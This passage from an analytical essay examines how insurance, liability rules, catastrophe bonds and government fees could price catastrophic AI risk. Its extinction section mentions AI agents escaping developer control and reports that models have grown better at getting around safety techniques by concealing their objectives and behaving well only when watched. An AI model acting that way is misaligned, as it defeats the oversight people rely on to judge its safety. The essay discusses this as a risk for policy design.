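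| It is 5 times expected claims | 1 in 83 | 1 in 50 |
| It is 11 times expected claims | 1 in 183 | 1 in 110 |

Actuaries in the warranty experiment charged the last multiple when the computers would either all fail or all work and the odds of failure were uncertain. An insurer covering an AI developer is in a fairly similar position. The same quotes are therefore consistent with a catastrophe every ten years or one every two centuries.

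The cost of capital makes the quotes even harder to interpret. If investors had to set aside $470 million for this one policy and wanted an 8 per cent annual return, they would need $37.6 million a year, more than the entire premium at the lower rate of 6 per cent. An insurer quoting that rate must therefore expect the same capital to back other policies too.

The quotes also can't show how likely a $1 trillion loss is. Suppose they imply a one-in-50 chance of a loss of at least $500 million. If the tail index is 1, a loss 2,000 times as large is 2,000 times as rare, so the chance of a loss of at least $1 trillion is one in 100,000. If the index is 0.7, that chance is about one in 10,000.

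### Seven proposals

Several writers have proposed ways to make developers, investors or governments responsible for more of the loss.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who sets the price | What still rewards safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cover from an outside insurer | The developer, through premiums | Insurers | Discounts, conditions and refusal of cover |
| Industry mutual | Developers together | The mutual | Premiums, and pressure from other members |
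| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, whom developers pay every year | Investors | Lower payments for better safety scores |
| Shared liability | The developer at fault, then its rivals | Nobody in advance | Fear of one's own accidents and of rivals' |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer | Courts | Fewer near misses, fewer awards |
| Government fee | The developer | A public agency | A lower fee, if the agency can measure safety |
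| Layered backstop | Insurers, then developers, then taxpayers | Insurers at the bottom, Congress at the top | Whatever loss stays in the lower layers |

Most of these first need a law that makes the developer liable, and American politicians have started to take an interest in liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

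### Compulsory cover

Trout wants a law that applies only to the few developers at the frontier and only to catastrophes, with a limit of at least $2 billion. Insurers would have to cover attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological and chemical weapons, which they normally exclude. The law would also bar captives, which are insurers owned by the firm they cover. A firm with a captive still bears its own losses, so no outsider has to judge how dangerous the firm is.

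If an insurer charged 6 to 10 per cent of the amount covered each year, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's figures, so the higher premium would equal about one day's revenue.

A $2 billion policy against a $1 trillion loss adds only $2 million a year to the expected compensation, but discounts on its premium could do more to encourage safety. Nuclear insurers have varied their premiums by up to about 40 per cent after inspections, and 40 per cent off a $200 million premium is $80 million. By comparison, a firm worth $50 billion would save only $25 million in expected liability by halving its chance of disaster. An insurer that charges heavily for uncertainty could therefore give a developer a stronger motive to reduce risk than one that prices accurately, provided it knows which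 safeguards deserve the discount.

Compulsory cover can do harm if the insurer doesn't know how much care a firm takes. Shavell has shown that a judgment-proof firm may then take less care than it would uninsured, because without insurance it at least stands to lose its own assets. With a $2 billion limit, this is a minor worry for a $50 billion firm, which would still lose everything else it owned, but a serious one for a start-up worth $1 billion.

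The law could also make cover cheaper by capping a developer's liability. Trout argues that a high enough cap would do little damage to safety, because precautions probably stop increasing beyond a certain size of loss. A developer might, for instance, take much the same precautions against a $20 billion accident as against a $200 billion one. That seems right for stopping thieves from copying a model, but less likely for a precaution that matters only in the very worst cases, such as cancelling a model altogether.

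AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* supports a mandate for a different reason, because an insurer that pays claims wants an accurate assessment, while a verification company working for the developer may want to keep its client. The article cites the institute that car insurers fund to rate cars for crash safety. But car insurers see enough crashes to find out whether the ratings work. CSIS wants governments to license independent verifiers so that underwriters can find out what their customers are doing. The two ideas are compatible if the insurer picks the verifier.

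### A mutual for AI developers

Compulsory insurance doesn't work if no one sells it. Trout suggests that governments encourage developers to set up a mutual, as American utilities did with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), and threaten to force ordinary insurers into a joint pool if they refuse. The mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research.

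Like the nuclear pool, a single insurer could invest in safety without rivals copying the results. But under a negligence rule, it would also have a reason to keep its members' safety standards low. Courts usually judge a firm against the industry's normal practice, so if one member improves its precautions, the others risk more lawsuits. Strict liability would remove this problem because members would pay for the harm they caused even if their precautions were normal for the industry.

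Many of the largest American law firms have set up mutuals, although they compete with each other and could buy commercial cover (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). A mutual for AI developers would have far fewer members. If five developers each paid $200 million a year, the mutual would need two years without a claim to save enough for one $2 billion payout. If the same flaw in all five members' models led to a $2 billion payout for each in the first year, the mutual would owe $10 billion and have $1 billion. It would need reinsurance, and reinsurers would face the same uncertainty that stopped ordinary insurers from selling the cover.

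### Making rivals pay

Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes in Lawfare that leading AI developers share liability for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. The proposal is modeled on American state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers help pay the claims of an insurer that fails.

Suppose five developers could each pay $100 billion, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a $300 billion loss. If one of them does, it pays its whole $100 billion and the other four pay $50 billion each. Every developer then has an expected liability of $100 million a year for its own accidents and

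*4 × 0.001 × $50 billion = $200 million a year*

for its rivals'. Each firm would have twice as much at stake in the others' safety as in its own, without losing any of its existing reason to be careful.

Friedman hopes the scheme would make firms monitor one another and slow their race. But a developer can't easily inspect a rival's unreleased model, and both companies may have good commercial reasons to prevent such inspections. The firms might find it easier to lobby for rules that keep small competitors out than to monitor one another. The scheme also can't pay out more than the firms are worth, so a $1 trillion loss would bankrupt all five and leave half the damage unpaid.

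### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising the money from investors instead of insurers, through catastrophe bonds like those insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put cash into a special company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the company would use the cash for compensation, and the investors would lose it.

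The article assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year and would want that amount back plus four to six times as much again:

*2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year*

If five developers each spent $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The 2 per cent is a guess, but the price is close to what insurers told Trout.

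Because investors put up the money in advance, they can't refuse to pay or default after a disaster. The hard part is defining the event that releases the money. A trigger based on court awards would be accurate but could take years. One based on a measurable event, such as an AI system seizing more than a set amount of resources, would be faster but might release the money after a harmless incident or withhold it after a terrible one. A third kind would release the money when losses across the whole industry passed a threshold. This avoids arguments over whose model caused the losses but gives each developer less reason to prevent them.

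An AI disaster would probably also push down technology shares, so investors in AI catastrophe bonds would lose money on them just as their other holdings fell. Hurricane bonds carry little of this risk. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That would help some hedge funds, but the price of the bonds would probably reflect the cost of the bet.

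Developers with better scores on an independent index would pay less, to encourage safety. The reward is small at first, because no discount can save a developer more than the $10 million it pays, and AI Frontiers estimates that leading developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety and compliance. The article suggests the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. It also argues that if nobody bought the bonds, the danger would probably be greater than developers assume. That may be true, but investors also avoid things they can't assess, as the reinsurers' interviews showed.

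### Punitive damages for near misses

In a 2024 paper on tort law and AI, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed that courts make defendants pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused a modest injury in a way that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

For the firm worth $50 billion, expected harm is $1 billion a year and expected liability $50 million, which leaves $950 million that no court could collect afterwards. Suppose related near misses happen once every five years, each causing $10 million of actual harm. The extra damages for each one should be

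*$950 million ÷ 0.2 = $4.75 billion*

The firm can afford that. It now expects to pay about $1 billion a year in total, so its accounts reflect the full harm, and no one has to insure a trillion dollars.

To calculate the award, a court must know how likely the catastrophe was and how often near misses occur. If near misses happen every year, the right figure is $950 million, a fifth as much. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one is 475 times. The proposal gives developers a strong reason to hide near misses, much as some employers hide injuries to protect their premiums. It also can't charge for a catastrophe that happens without a near miss first.

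### Government fees and a federal backstop

A government could charge for the same risk without waiting for a near miss. Trout has suggested that the state openly act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on their risk. For catastrophes too large for the state to pay for, the premium would work like a Pigouvian tax on a harmful activity, and the government could spend the money on safety.

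In the running example, the fee would be $950 million a year. It would be $95 million if the chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000, and $9.5 billion if the chance were one in 100. Trout suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might be used to set the price, but says they need much more work. A flat fee would be simpler and discourage some training of dangerous models, but it would not reward a careful developer. Trout cites the American oil spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, as the kind of scheme that creates the worst moral hazard.

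CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop like the Price-Anderson Act and phase it in. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes mandatory private insurance, then an industry pool, then federal reinsurance for the largest losses. The pool would cover recurring losses that are not catastrophic, which seems wasteful because private insurers can probably learn to cover those. It would be more useful for losses just above the private insurers' limit.

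Suppose private insurers paid the first $2 billion of a $1 trillion loss and the industry paid the next $50 billion. Taxpayers, as the backstop, would pay the remaining $948 billion, or about 95 per cent.

### Terrorism insurance after 2001

The American government has run a backstop for terrorism insurance for more than two decades. Before September 2001, insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion of the roughly $80 billion in total damage. Insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. Trout reports that the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

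Before September 11, 2001, terrorist attacks in the United States and elsewhere had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but American insurers hardly reacted. They knew terrorism was a risk and covered it without charging for it. Trout instead treats the September 11 attacks as a risk that insurers had failed to imagine, unlike reactor accidents, which they knew about and charged for. Many insurers now cover AI losses without charging for them, through policies that neither mention nor exclude AI ("silent AI cover").

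Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government shares the cost of a major attack. Under the version in force since 2020, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant policies. It also pays 20 per cent of anything above that, and the government pays the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $5 billion of claims would pay

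*$200 million + 20% × $4.8 billion = $1.16 billion*

and the government would pay $3.84 billion. The scheme covers no more than $100 billion a year in total, a tenth of the AI loss in the example.

The government backstop for terrorism insurance made cover available again. Insurers still bear enough of the losses to care how likely an attack is, and firms now sell them models of terrorist attacks. Underwriters doubt these models but prefer them to nothing. However, as with the second tier of nuclear cover, the government charges nothing in advance for the risk. It recovers some of its costs through surcharges on policyholders after an attack.

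Free reinsurance may have made insurers careless. In a 2011 study of insurance bought by large American companies, Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky found that insurers had spread their terrorism risks less widely than their ordinary property risks, and cited the free federal protection as a reason. An AI insurer with the same protection might not worry much if most of its customers rented one company's model. The study is about insurers, so it can't show whether building owners became less careful.

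A free government backstop for AI developers could do more harm than the one for terrorism, because developers choose what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Building owners had little influence over terrorists; they could hire guards but could not stop hijackers from boarding a plane in another city. Charging developers for the backstop in advance, and making them pay a large share of losses before taxpayers do, would reduce the danger.

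### Would this subsidise developers?

Critics call the cap on nuclear liability a subsidy, and they could reasonably say the same of a free government backstop for AI losses. A judgment-proof developer already receives a kind of subsidy, because it imposes risks that it will never pay for. A backstop alone moves the unpaid loss from victims to taxpayers and leaves the developer's expected liability unchanged. The subsidy grows if Congress also caps what the developer owes, or if customers buy more AI because the government will compensate anyone it hurts. A government that expects to compensate victims anyway would do better to say so in advance and charge developers for the coverage.

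Insurance might also displace direct regulation. If a mutual insurer employs the experts on frontier models, the government may never hire its own, and legislators may decide that the problem is under control. Trout acknowledges this risk but argues that private insurers sometimes help regulators, as when they promoted the airbag and then lobbied for a law requiring it. The threat of government action can also keep a private body strict. This worked for nuclear reactors because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act on warnings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, so the example supports having both private oversight and a government regulator.

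The last worry is that insurers will lobby to limit their customers' liability. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. These answers are decent for an ordinary insurer with thousands of customers in different trades, but weaker for a mutual owned by a handful of AI companies, because its interests in court and in Congress would match theirs.

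### Human extinction

Anthropic's prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. No insurer can cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one. A buyer would have no reason to want the policy, and a seller could promise any sum because it would never have to pay.

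Trout argues that charging for smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, because the two probably share some causes. For example, an insurer that covers damage by AI agents that escape their developer's control might give a discount for better containment, and the same containment could stop a far more dangerous system. Safeguards against the theft of models could help in the same way.

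A developer can lower its premium by fixing the mistakes that lead to claims while its next model becomes more capable of causing much greater harm. Nolan notes that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. If such a model behaves well whenever it might be caught, its claims record will look excellent. Some precautions would also bring no discount. For example, delaying a powerful model by a year might cost its developer billions of dollars and prevent hardly any ordinary claims.

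A government fee could in principle cover extinction, since it doesn't depend on anyone being paid afterwards. Suppose the government valued each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, much less than American regulators normally use. If a model had a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing extinction, the annual fee would be $800 billion, about twelve times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. A government that believed this estimate would be better off refusing permission to train the model. At one in 10 million, the fee would be $800 million, or about four days of that revenue.
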